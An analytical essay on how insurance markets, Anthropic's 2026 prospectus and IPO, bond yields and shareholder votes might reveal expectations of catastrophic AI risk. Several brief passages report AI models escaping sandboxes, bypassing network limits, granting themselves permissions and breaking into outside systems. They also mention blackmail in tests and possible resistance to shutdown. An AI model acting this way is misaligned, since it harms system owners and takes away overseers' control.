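Anthropic can now pay much larger bills itself. It had raised $32 billion from investors by October 2025, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the prospectus as quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. A $300 million insurance policy would add about 0.2% to those holdings. In November Anthropic raised about $79 billion more, before fees,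 by selling 956 million shares at $83 each, based on figures in Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

These sums make part of Trout's 2025 analysis out of date. He thought it plausible that a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt several AI startups, though not that it would bankrupt Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. He was unsure whether Anthropic and OpenAI could raise enough new money to survive one. By June 2026 Anthropic held more than six times $20 billion. It cannot use all of that money to pay damages, because it has also signed cloud computing contracts worth around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel.

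No comparable information about OpenAI is public. The company confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026 and said it had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In late November, *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (Khaleej Times, 2026) still described a share sale by OpenAI as a possibility. If the draft describes the company's insurance, the public will be able to read that description only once OpenAI goes ahead with an offering.

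### What Anthropic's prospectus says about insurance

In its prospectus, published on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warns that its insurance may not cover all the liabilities that could arise from other people's misuse of its models, from the models' own behaviour, or from their use in high-risk settings, according to National Law Review. The company calls the AI insurance market "nascent and evolving" and says it may be unable to buy some kinds of cover on reasonable terms, "or at all".

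According to the most widely quoted passage, no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have enough "capacity or expertise" to insure against the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that investors cannot later claim they weren't warned. They therefore have good reason to mention even remote dangers and little reason to say how likely those dangers are. The passage also gives only Anthropic's opinion of insurers, and the company's lawyers could have written it even if no insurer had ever turned the company down.

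Simple arithmetic supports the warning about capacity for the very largest losses. Trout puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers (their assets minus what they owe) at around $1.1 trillion. Mint puts Anthropic's value at the time of the share sale at about $1.5 trillion. Damages large enough to wipe out the company could therefore exceed the whole industry's surplus. These figures do not explain why a developer would have trouble buying $1 billion of cover.

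According to Sellers, the prospectus also discloses that directors' and officers' insurance is becoming more expensive for Anthropic. Nearly every company pays more for this cover when it lists its shares, because it gains many new shareholders who could sue. An outsider could learn something about AI from the increase only by comparing it with what other companies of similar size paid when they listed.

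### The rates insurers mentioned to Trout

The only published rates for insuring frontier developers against catastrophe come from Trout's conversations with insurers. He considers a law that would require these companies to buy such cover and would bar policies from excluding attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under that law, a few large insurers in the surplus lines market might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of about 6–10% of the limit. If the law required much more than $500 million, he expects that insurers would not offer enough cover to meet the requirement.

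At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18–30 million a year. If the premium were two to ten times the expected loss, and every claim used up the limit, it would imply a 0.6% to 5% chance of a claim each year.

This is weak evidence, even before anyone converts it into a probability. Trout does not say how many insurers he spoke to, who they were, or whether any of them had authority to sign a policy. None of them was risking money by answering. At the time of the conversations, the developers were much smaller, their agents were less capable, and the incidents of 2026 had not yet happened. Trout's employer also sells AI insurance, although an estimate that makes cover look expensive and scarce does not obviously help its sales.

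The rates also depend on the hypothetical law. Without it, Trout expects insurers either to refuse cover, or to charge more than 10% of the limit and add so many exclusions that the cover is worth much less. The 6–10% range is therefore a rough idea of what some insurers might ask under particular conditions, rather than a market price.

### Four explanations for the shortage

George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal, in an article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, that the biggest AI companies would be willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The shortage could have at least four causes, each of which would lead to somewhat different behaviour: insurers may think a catastrophe is likely, they may be unable to estimate the risk, the sums may exceed their capital, or developers may not want more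 cover at the price on offer.

| Explanation | Price of the first $50 million of cover | If insurers had more capital | If a developer let insurers test its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers think a catastrophe is likely | High at most insurers | Little change | Better terms only if the results were reassuring |
| Insurers cannot estimate the risk | High, but very different from one insurer to another | Little change | Better terms even after mediocre results |
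| The sums exceed insurers' capital | Moderate, with a steep rise for higher layers | Higher limits | Little change |
| Developers do not want more cover | Above what developers will pay | Lower prices, perhaps more sales | Little change unless the price fell |

If insurers think a catastrophe is likely, that should make cover expensive rather than unavailable. An insurer that put the chance of a loss at 20% a year could still sell $100 million of cover for, say, $40 million. Cover would disappear only if developers refused to pay that much or knew more about their own risk than the insurer did. Insurers do sell some policies to the major AI companies, so they evidently don't all regard a loss as close to certain.

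Insurers who expected a national-scale disaster would also have reason to worry about the rest of their business, including life and property policies. Instead, the industry is competing to insure AI data centres, which Aon calls its "biggest ever opportunity". An insurer could want that business and still be afraid of covering the developer's liability, because data centre policies mainly cover damage to the buildings and equipment, and an AI agent could do great harm elsewhere without damaging either.

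Some insurers may expect ruinous lawsuits rather than accidents. The Financial Times reported that they feared "nuclear verdicts", or extremely large damages awards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Several large copyright suits were already under way at the time, and no insurer would take on an existing lawsuit for less than it expected to pay. A developer could find out how much this matters by asking for two quotes, one with and one without coverage for copyright claims and all existing lawsuits. If the quote without that coverage were much cheaper, fear of AI accidents would be a smaller part of the problem.

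**Insurers cannot estimate the risk.** This explanation fits the surveys in which underwriters charged more when probabilities were disputed and tended to refuse coverage when they suspected they were missing an important fact. It also fits the way developers work, because the systems they deploy during a policy may not exist when the insurer sets the price. Bloomberg Law advises buyers of AI insurance to check whether a policy covers the more capable systems they may deploy before it expires.

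Insurers may also not have tried very hard. One insider told Trout that if catastrophic AI risk were only a small part of a broad policy, an insurer might at best set up a working group, and at worst add the task to somebody's "already crowded desk". That is understandable when limits are low, because the premium for a $100 million policy cannot fund much research into how AI systems fail.

Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, may make it possible to test this explanation. If insurers could read the evaluators' findings and then offered Anthropic more cover than a similar developer without such evaluators, a lack of information was probably part of what had held them back. If they offered no more, either something else was holding them back or they did not trust the evaluators.

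Trout estimates that the largest single property and casualty policies have limits in the low billions of dollars, and that a few companies combine policies to reach a total of up to $20 billion. He expects cover for AI developers to run short at $500 million, one-fortieth of that total. The industry has enough money to offer one developer more than $500 million, but not enough to cover the worst scenarios in Anthropic's prospectus.

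Insurers may still be unwilling to use that money because a single fault could lead to claims from many customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford such correlated losses, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits*. Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 businesses that use the same model, and a fault in the model would cost the insurer $1 million per business, or $2 billion in total. Selling the model's developer a policy with a $25 million limit would increase that potential loss by just over 1%.

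Such an insurer reduces its risk only a little by turning down the developer, and much more by excluding AI from its 2,000 other policies. An insurer with few business customers would have more room to cover a developer. If insurers like that offered much higher limits than the rest, correlated losses would be a good explanation for the shortage of coverage.

Insurers and reinsurers had plenty of capital in 2026, which should have helped to settle whether a shortage of capital is the obstacle. Nick Studer of Marsh still said in October that there was "too little capacity" for the risks of the AI boom, but he added that this was changing and gave no figures. If OpenAI's insurance limit had stayed near its 2025 level while capital became cheaper, a general shortage of capital would be unlikely to explain it.

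**Developers do not want more cover.** Lewin-Smith, who would like to sell them cover, claims they would buy billions of dollars of it but does not say at what price. At 8%, a $500 million policy would cost Anthropic $40 million a year and cover a loss equal to 0.4% of the money it held in June. A $20 billion policy would give more meaningful protection but cost $1.6 billion a year. According to thezvi, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, so the annual premium would take most of that quarter's operating profit.

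Developers may still buy policies with limits that are tiny compared with their cash because they want to reassure regulators and investors. Trout expects the largest AI companies to use captives if that is legal. To find out whether demand or supply is the main constraint on cover, a researcher would need brokers' records of how much cover each developer asked for, what insurers offered, and which offers the developer turned down.

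On the available evidence, uncertainty and correlated losses seem to best explain the shortage of cover between a few hundred million dollars and about $20 billion, though developers may not want much more cover at the rates Trout mentions. Above $20 billion, a lack of capital is enough to explain the shortage. Little evidence suggests that insurers have studied the developers' systems and concluded that a catastrophe is likely.

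### A test from the incidents of 2026

Better evidence could come from periods when a developer knew about a serious incident and the public did not. Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026, that its models had got into outside systems in incidents dating back to April. Google confirmed in September that something similar had happened with its agents in May. If insurers learn things the public does not, some might have raised prices, reduced limits or changed policy wording for these companies before the disclosures. The attack on Hugging Face is less useful here because it became public within days.

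The period to examine starts when the developer discovered the incident. If Anthropic discovered in July what its models had done in April, it had nothing to tell an insurer in May. After the discovery, it had a reason to tell its insurers. Professional liability and cyber policies often let a policyholder report an event that might lead to a claim, so that the current policy will cover a lawsuit filed after it expires. A developer could therefore have told its insurers about a break-in weeks before it told the public.

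Even a well-informed insurer would usually have had to wait for the next renewal to change the price. Suppose Anthropic and Google each renew their policies once a year on a random date, and each company knew about its incident immediately. Anthropic's incidents were secret for at least three months and Google's for about four, so the chances that a renewal fell within those periods are roughly one in four for Anthropic and one in three for Google. The chance that neither company renewed while its incidents were secret is therefore about 50%. If Google covers these risks through its own captive insurer, there may also be no outside insurer whose price could have changed.

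The Wall Street Journal's October report describes the market after the disclosures and gives no earlier prices. The break-ins were already public when it mentioned Verisk's possible exclusions for AI agents, so those exclusions are not evidence of private knowledge. Verisk's exclusions for generative AI are not evidence of it either, because they came out nine months before the earliest of Anthropic's incidents. Brokers had also complained in 2025 about a lack of cover for developers. It is still unclear whether any insurer changed its terms for Anthropic or Google before the public knew.

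Brokers and insurers could answer this question with records they probably already have. For each developer, a researcher would need the dates when it learned of an incident and when it told its insurers, and every quote from the months before and after, with the limit, premium, deductible and exclusions. The researcher would also need quotes for developers that had no incident. Suppose the premium for a developer with a secret break-in rose from 8% to 11% of the limit between March and June, while its rivals' premiums rose from 8% to 9%. The shared one-point increase could reflect the underwriting cycle or general worry about AI agents. The extra two points would be good evidence that the insurer had learned something about that developer, especially if its questions to the company had changed at the same time.

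If the rates had moved together, it could have been because the developer had not told its insurer about the incident, because the insurer thought it too minor to matter, or because competition kept the price down. The date the developer notified its insurer would help rule out the first explanation, and the underwriter's notes could distinguish between the other two.

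## What share prices, bond prices and prospectuses say about AI catastrophe

Insurers' quotes for frontier developers are private, but share and bond prices are public. Since November 19, 2026, these have included Anthropic's share price. Investors who expected an AI catastrophe would presumably pay less for these shares and bonds. But a high share price doesn't show that shareholders think a catastrophe is unlikely, because they have less reason to worry about one than insurers or victims do.

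### What shareholders can lose

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and has a 1% chance per year of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion a year. If the catastrophe happens, the developer goes bankrupt and its shareholders lose their $1 trillion, but courts normally can't make them pay the rest. Their expected loss is therefore at most $10 billion a year, and other people bear at least $40 billion. If the developer could remove the risk for $20 billion a year, doing so would prevent $50 billion of expected harm, but the shareholders would lose money because they would save at most $10 billion.

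Shareholders also keep the gains from taking risks. If the same 1% risk came from releasing a new model early, and a successful release added $40 billion to the company's value, shareholders could expect to gain about $30 billion (99% of $40 billion, minus $10 billion). Once the harm to everyone else is included, the release has an expected cost of about $10 billion, leaving aside any benefit to customers. An insurer wouldn't share in the gains, because it would collect the same premium however well the model sold.

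Even a share price that fully reflected the shareholders' own losses would be hard to interpret, because a constant 1% yearly chance of losing everything lowers a share's value about as much as a one-point rise in the return that investors demand. If investors demand 10% a year and expect payouts to grow by 5% a year forever, they will pay 20 times the next year's payout. If they demand 11%, they will pay about 17 times that payout, which is 17% less.

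Analysts disagree by much more than 17% about the value of the ordinary business. In *Anthropic*, a research note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) put Anthropic's fair value at $180–290 billion if its profit margins disappointed and $1.15–1.65 trillion if they were excellent. An outsider could not pick out a 17% discount for catastrophe within that range. The discount would also be the same whether the catastrophe did $5 trillion or $50 trillion of harm.

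### Investors who own the whole market

Many pension funds and index funds own shares in almost every listed company, so they would also lose money on other companies that a catastrophe damaged. Suppose such a fund owns 1% of every company, and half of the $4 trillion that the developer can't pay falls on other listed companies. The fund would lose $10 billion on the developer and $20 billion on the others. Its expected loss is $300 million a year, three times that of an investor who owns 1% of the developer and nothing else. The fund's loss still doesn't include the other $2 trillion, which falls on households and governments.

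This kind of investor has a stronger financial interest in safety, but the developer's share price would hardly reflect it. Selling the shares would not protect the fund's other holdings, and an index fund can't sell them while they remain in the index. The fund does have some reason to pay less for shares that would collapse at the same time as the rest of its portfolio. Otherwise, it can influence the developer mainly by voting its shares and pressing managers to change course.

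### What is new in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic devotes 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to risk, according to CBS News, and warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list even remote risks to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length of the section is not good evidence of danger. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

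Specific statements are more useful. According to Bloomberg Law, the prospectus reports that some models have got around limits on their network access, broken out of sandboxes and given themselves permissions nobody had granted them. It also warns that models could resist being shut down or pass on hard-to-detect flaws to their successors, and that new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them and add safeguards.

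Little of this was new to people who follow the company. Anthropic had already published tests in 2025 in which its models resorted to blackmail, and it disclosed the break-ins by its agents in July 2026. The newer information, which outsiders could not easily have found elsewhere, seems to be about contracts and insurance, such as the uncapped indemnities and the rising cost of directors' and officers' cover.

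Candour also carries legal risk. Anthropic warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). A coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

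Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but not to the public. He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks, including the loss of skills among workers who rely on AI, which he says is missing from the prospectus. The omission is not surprising, since a prospectus is written for investors, but it means that even an honest risk section would understate the danger to the public.

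Changes in later filings could be more informative than the list of risks in the prospectus. As a listed company, Anthropic has to publish an updated account of its risks every year. If a later report says that something the prospectus mentioned only as a possibility has happened, or leaves out an earlier warning, outsiders can ask what changed.

### What investors paid for Anthropic

Anthropic planned to sell its shares for $70–78 each but raised the price to $83 after strong demand. On November 19 the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The closing price was 17% above the offer price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). A first-day gain of this size is fairly normal in the United States, where banks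 tend to set the offer price a little low.

Buyers had plenty of warnings. The day before trading began, about 80 technology researchers, executives and academics called Anthropic reckless in a public statement, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). On the first day of trading, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Taken literally, that promise could mean delaying products and losing revenue.

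Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, valued the shares at $92. The risks he named to The National were slower growth, the cost of developing and running models, and competition. An investor who accepted his valuation, but thought it left out a catastrophe that would make the shares worthless, could have put the chance of one at almost 10% and still expected to break even at the $83 offer price (90% of $92 is about $83). Buyers at that price may therefore have been quite worried about a catastrophe. A buyer at $97.17 must have valued the shares at more than $92 before allowing for a catastrophe, but the price doesn't show how much more.

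### Share prices after the incidents of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face had no publicly traded shares when AI agents broke into outside systems that spring and summer, or when the developers disclosed the break-ins. Any stock-market reaction could only have appeared in the share prices of their suppliers, customers and part-owners, which rise and fall for many other reasons.

In one clear case, share prices fell on Monday, September 14, two days after Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in an essay. Nvidia fell by 3%, AMD by 4% and Intel by 6%, while SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, fell by 11%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also said that the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026, which could explain much of SoftBank's fall.

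The falls in chip shares look more like a reaction to the proposed slowdown than to the danger of a catastrophe. A slowdown would reduce chip sales, but it would also make a catastrophe less likely, which should please investors who fear one. The essay may also have convinced some investors that the danger was greater than they had thought. Both effects would push chip shares down, so the size of the fall doesn't show how much each contributed.

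Bad commercial news led to a larger fall on December 4. Nvidia dropped by almost 8% and the data centre company CoreWeave by 11% after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled nearly 20% below its target, according to NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?*. Here too there was a second cause, a Semafor report that Nvidia might delay a regulatory filing, as Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) notes.

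Economists use event studies to separate one piece of news from others. They estimate how much a share price usually moves with the market, then subtract that movement from its actual change. If Nvidia usually fell 1.5% when the market fell 1%, and on the day of an incident the market fell 1% and Nvidia fell 3%, only half of Nvidia's drop would be specific to the company. But AI companies now make up so much of the market that this method could also subtract part of the reaction to the incident. It also can't separate two pieces of AI news from the same weekend.

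Researchers can reduce the second problem by averaging over many events. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) did this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500 moved very differently around those dates than around randomly chosen ones. However, these events were model releases rather than accidents, and good news about sales could have offset any fear they caused.

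### Corporate bonds

A bondholder's position is more like an insurer's. If all goes well, bondholders get fixed interest and their money back, but no share in extra profits. In return for the risk that a company won't repay them, they demand a credit spread, which is interest above what the government pays.

In the example of the $1 trillion developer, the catastrophe would wipe out nearly all of the bondholders' money too, because victims' claims for damages usually rank equally with ordinary bonds in a bankruptcy. If the company had $100 billion left, and owed $50 billion to bondholders and $5 trillion to victims, both groups would get about two cents on the dollar. A 1% yearly chance of such a catastrophe would add about one percentage point to the bonds' spread, even without a risk load. That would be easy to notice, because companies with good credit ratings often pay a total spread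 of only about one point in calm markets.

However, some of the largest AI borrowers have other income that could repay their debts. Meta, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, has issued about $27 billion of bonds in a single sale, according to the economist Basil Halperin in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Credit rating agencies also judge whether a borrower will repay, so liability for AI harm should lower a company's rating only if it is large enough to threaten repayment. A rich company could therefore do tens of billions of dollars of damage and keep a good rating.

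Andrews and Farboodi also examined average spreads for American companies with good credit ratings. Spreads widened around model releases that disappointed forecasters and narrowed slightly, though not significantly, around releases that impressed them. On average, lenders seem to have worried more about AI falling short than about it becoming dangerous. But most of the companies in these averages would not be liable for an AI accident.

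### Why expecting extinction could raise interest rates

A more ambitious approach looks at interest rates on government bonds instead of at individual companies. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, consider two extreme outcomes, one in which AI raises world economic growth above 30% a year and one in which it kills everyone. They argue that people who expected either outcome would save less, because they would have little use for savings if they were soon to be very rich or dead. Borrowers would then have to offer higher interest to attract savings.

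A textbook formula known as the Ramsey rule gives the size of the effect:

r = ρ + δ + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ measures how impatient people are, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and g is 2%, the real rate is 3% with no risk of extinction. Adding a 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 4%. With no risk of extinction and growth of 30%, it would be 31%.

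Share prices are harder to interpret because extinction would make shares worthless, while faster growth might raise their value. The effect of growth is also uncertain, because faster growth may raise interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today. Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth, using inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and survey data from 89 countries.

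In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from the low interest rates of the time that either transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years or financial markets were badly wrong. Rates have since risen. On March 31, 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the normal historical range. He concluded that investors were not confidently expecting 30% growth any time soon, but thought it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5%.

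The same is true of a moderate chance of extinction. At a real rate of 2%, a promise of $100 in 30 years costs $55 today. If investors think there is a 10% chance that they will be dead by then, they should pay 10% less, which raises the rate to 2.36%. The table gives the rate for other probabilities, assuming nothing else changes.

| Chance that the money is worthless to investors in 30 years | Price today of $100 in 30 years | 30-year real interest rate |
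|---|---|---|
| 0% | $55 | 2.00% |
| 10% | $50 | 2.36% |
| 20% | $44 | 2.76% |
| 50% | $28 | 4.38% |

A rate of 2.75% could therefore mean that the ordinary rate is 2.75% and investors see no risk of extinction, or that the ordinary rate is 2% and they put the chance of extinction at about 20%. Since nobody knows the ordinary rate that precisely, the level of interest rates is evidence against near-certain extinction within 30 years, but not against a 20% chance of it.

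### Yields fell when new models came out

Changes in interest rates around AI news might be easier to interpret than the level of rates. If new models made investors expect explosive growth or extinction, yields (the interest rates that bonds offer at their current price) should rise. But Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the 30 model release dates they studied. The average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks.

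To check whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. If releases had no effect, results this extreme would occur about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time in a window of 30. The evidence is stronger, at 0.7% and 4%, for the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus brought forward their predicted date for general AI. The other 13 releases had no significant effect.

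In the simplest model, falling yields mean that investors became less optimistic about growth or came to think extinction (or extreme abundance) less likely. The average release would have lowered the yearly probability of such an outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, or 2.9 points over all 30 releases. Investors would therefore have to have started with a yearly probability of at least 2.9%, which amounts to almost 60% over 30 years. It is hard to believe that bond investors thought this in 2022, or that impressive new models then reassured them. Andrews and Farboodi also find the estimates surprisingly large.

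They test whether changing fears of extinction could be the whole explanation by comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same percentage and leave their ratio unchanged. The ratio changed at long maturities, though at some of them the change was only marginally significant. Something else must have contributed, such as lower expected inflation.

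Several explanations don't require investors to think about extinction. AI may make rich people richer, and they save a larger share of their income. Workers who fear for their wages may also save more. The bond manager PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* takes a similar view, that AI could increase demand for safe assets and lower real rates for some years. Faster growth might also improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer, but the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

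The combined effect of all AI news on yields may also be smaller than Andrews and Farboodi found, because their main sample includes only releases of closed models. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download.

The theory also has problems. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings new goods that people badly want, such as a cure for ageing, people might save to buy them even if they expect to be rich. People who fear extinction might also keep saving in case it doesn't happen. Theorists can predict higher or lower interest rates by changing their assumptions about who gains from AI. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative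 AI Expectations* (2025) predicts higher rates because people compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives, while a 2026 paper by the same economist explains how AI could lower them.

The most serious objection to using bond yields to judge catastrophic risk may be that fear of a smaller disaster moves them in the opposite direction from fear of extinction. If AI caused a deep depression but the US government still paid its debts, its bonds would be very valuable, so investors who feared this would buy them and push yields down. Investors who feared both a depression and extinction might have no net effect on yields, so yields could stay flat even if investors were very worried.

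### Catastrophes that investors could price

A contract that paid $1 million if humanity died out would have a price close to zero whether the chance of extinction was 1% or 50%, because nobody would be left to collect the money. No share, bond or insurance policy could pay anyone after extinction either. Fear of extinction can at most lower the price of everything that pays out later, which is the small and ambiguous effect in the table.

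Markets could price a catastrophe that left courts, exchanges and money working. One existing tool is a put option, the right to sell a share at a fixed price. An option to sell Anthropic shares at $10 would be worth something only if investors thought the company might collapse. But it would also pay out if a rival made Claude obsolete, so its price would reflect the risk of commercial failure as well as catastrophe.

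A catastrophe bond could be tied directly to the damage an AI failure causes. Investors might put up $100 million and lose it if a single failure caused more than $1 trillion of damage. The terms would have to name someone to decide whether AI was the cause and how much damage it did, and that decision could take years. The bond would not need to cover the damage, so a small one could show outsiders how investors price the risk of an accident 10,000 times its size. If investors demanded a spread of 5%, and spreads for such an unfamiliar risk were usually five to ten times the expected loss, the implied chance of a trillion-dollar accident would be 0.5–1% a year.

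## Votes, engagement and lending terms as pressure on AI companies

A share price combines the views of everyone who trades, but investors can also question a company directly and make demands of it. Outsiders could learn something about AI risk from the answers, and the demands could change what the company does. A tool that informs outsiders may not change the company's behavior, and vice versa.

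### What each tool can force a company to disclose

Large investors often start with a private meeting, which the industry calls engagement. The company doesn't have to answer their questions. In the United States, Regulation FD bars listed companies from giving selected shareholders important facts that the public does not have, unless those shareholders agree to keep them secret. A fund that agreed would generally have to stop trading the shares until the facts became public. A fund that wants to keep trading may therefore hear less about a failed safety test than an insurer would under a nondisclosure agreement.

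A shareholder resolution is a more public form of pressure. Shareholders vote on it at a company's annual meeting, and it typically asks for a report. Under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a company has to print an eligible proposal in its own voting materials, which saves the proposer the cost of contacting other shareholders, as Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* explains. The company also has to publish the result. Most resolutions are advisory, so the company usually doesn't have to write the report even if the resolution wins a majority. Some requests succeed without a vote because investors withdraw the proposal in return for a promise from the company.

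Votes against directors can have more force. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, a director who fails to win a majority has to offer to resign. This seldom matters, since directors of American technology companies won 94.3% support on average in 2026, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights*. A vote against a director also does not force the company to disclose anything, and it does not show what the voter objected to.

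Selling shares doesn't force a company to disclose anything either. The buyer pays the seller, so a sale hurts the company only if it lowers the share price, which makes raising new capital more expensive. Refusing to buy new shares would hurt a developer more, but only if other investors also refused, and investors ordered far more Anthropic shares than the company had to sell.

Lenders can write their demands into loan agreements. These usually require the borrower to send regular accounts and report major lawsuits, and a lender could add a duty to report serious AI incidents. Some loans already adjust the interest rate, typically by a few hundredths of a percentage point, depending on whether the borrower meets environmental targets. On a $10 billion loan, a change of 0.05 points is worth $5 million a year, which a frontier developer would hardly notice. A duty to report incidents might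 achieve more, but the lender would normally not share the reports.

Shareholders who lost money can sue a company over misleading statements, and if an American court lets the case proceed, the company has to hand over relevant internal documents. Most such cases settle before a trial makes much of this material public. *Apple Shareholders Stunted* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) mentions a case in which investors complained that Apple had overstated its progress on new AI features. That lawsuit is about delayed features, not harm caused by AI.

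### How shareholders voted on AI from 2024 to 2026

The percentages in the table come from the companies' published results, news reports and Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser (a firm that recommends how investors should vote). The fourth column leaves out the ten-vote shares that give founders control of Alphabet and Meta. Microsoft, Apple and Amazon have no such shares.

| Company and year | Request | Votes in favour | Without ten-vote shares | Company's response or next step |
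|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2024 | Report on sources of AI training data | 36.2% | Same | Cited existing safeguards |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | 18.7% | Same | Cited existing safeguards |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Report on AI for oil and gas production | 9.7% | Same | Similar request in 2025 |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on oversight of AI data | 13.4% | Same | Not on the 2026 ballot |
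| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on censorship in generative AI | 0.7% | Same | Not on the 2026 ballot |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on AI for oil and gas production | 8.8% | Same | Not on the 2026 ballot |
| Apple, 2024 | Report on the use of AI | Over 36% | Same | AI data proposal in 2025 |
| Apple, 2026 | Report on AI and energy strategy | No vote | – | Sought to exclude it; proposer withdrew it |
| Amazon, 2025 | Report on climate goals and AI data centres | 20.1% | Same | Same request in 2026 |
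| Amazon, 2026 | Report on climate goals and AI data centres | 18.4% | Same | Said it already discloses enough |
| Amazon, 2026 | Workers' advisory council on AI | 0.001% | Same | – |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Report on oversight of AI data | 12.3% | Not calculated | Same request in 2026 |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data | 12.2% | 37.6% | Cited existing oversight |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% | Cited its AI principles |
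| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on climate goals and AI data centres | 7.3% | 22.6% | Said it already discloses enough |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the audit committee oversee AI | 3.7% | 11.5% | Cited a new risk committee |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on water used for AI | 1.5% | 4.6% | Cited existing reports |
| Meta, 2025 | Report on oversight of AI data | 9.9% | Not calculated | Same request in 2026 |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data | 10.2% | At least 26% | – |
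| Meta, 2026 | Report on climate goals and AI data centres | 6.9% | At least 18% | Said it already discloses enough |

Alphabet does not publish votes by type of share, so any figure adjusted for its ten-vote shares is an estimate. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a data vendor, assumes that every ten-vote share opposed the shareholders' proposals. The request about AI data won 1.51 billion of 12.37 billion votes. Without the 8.36 billion votes from the ten-vote shares, it won about 38% of the remaining 4.01 billion. If insiders had cast one vote per share instead of ten, support would have been about 31%.

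Meta's founder controlled 60.8% of the voting power, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). If every shareholder voted, the others cast 39.2% of the votes, and the 10.2% support for the AI data report amounted to 26% of their votes. If turnout among them was lower, that share was higher.

These adjustments matter most for comparing companies. Support for the request about climate goals appears much lower at Alphabet and Meta than at Amazon mostly because of the special shares. Alphabet's outside shareholders may even have supported it slightly more than Amazon's did.

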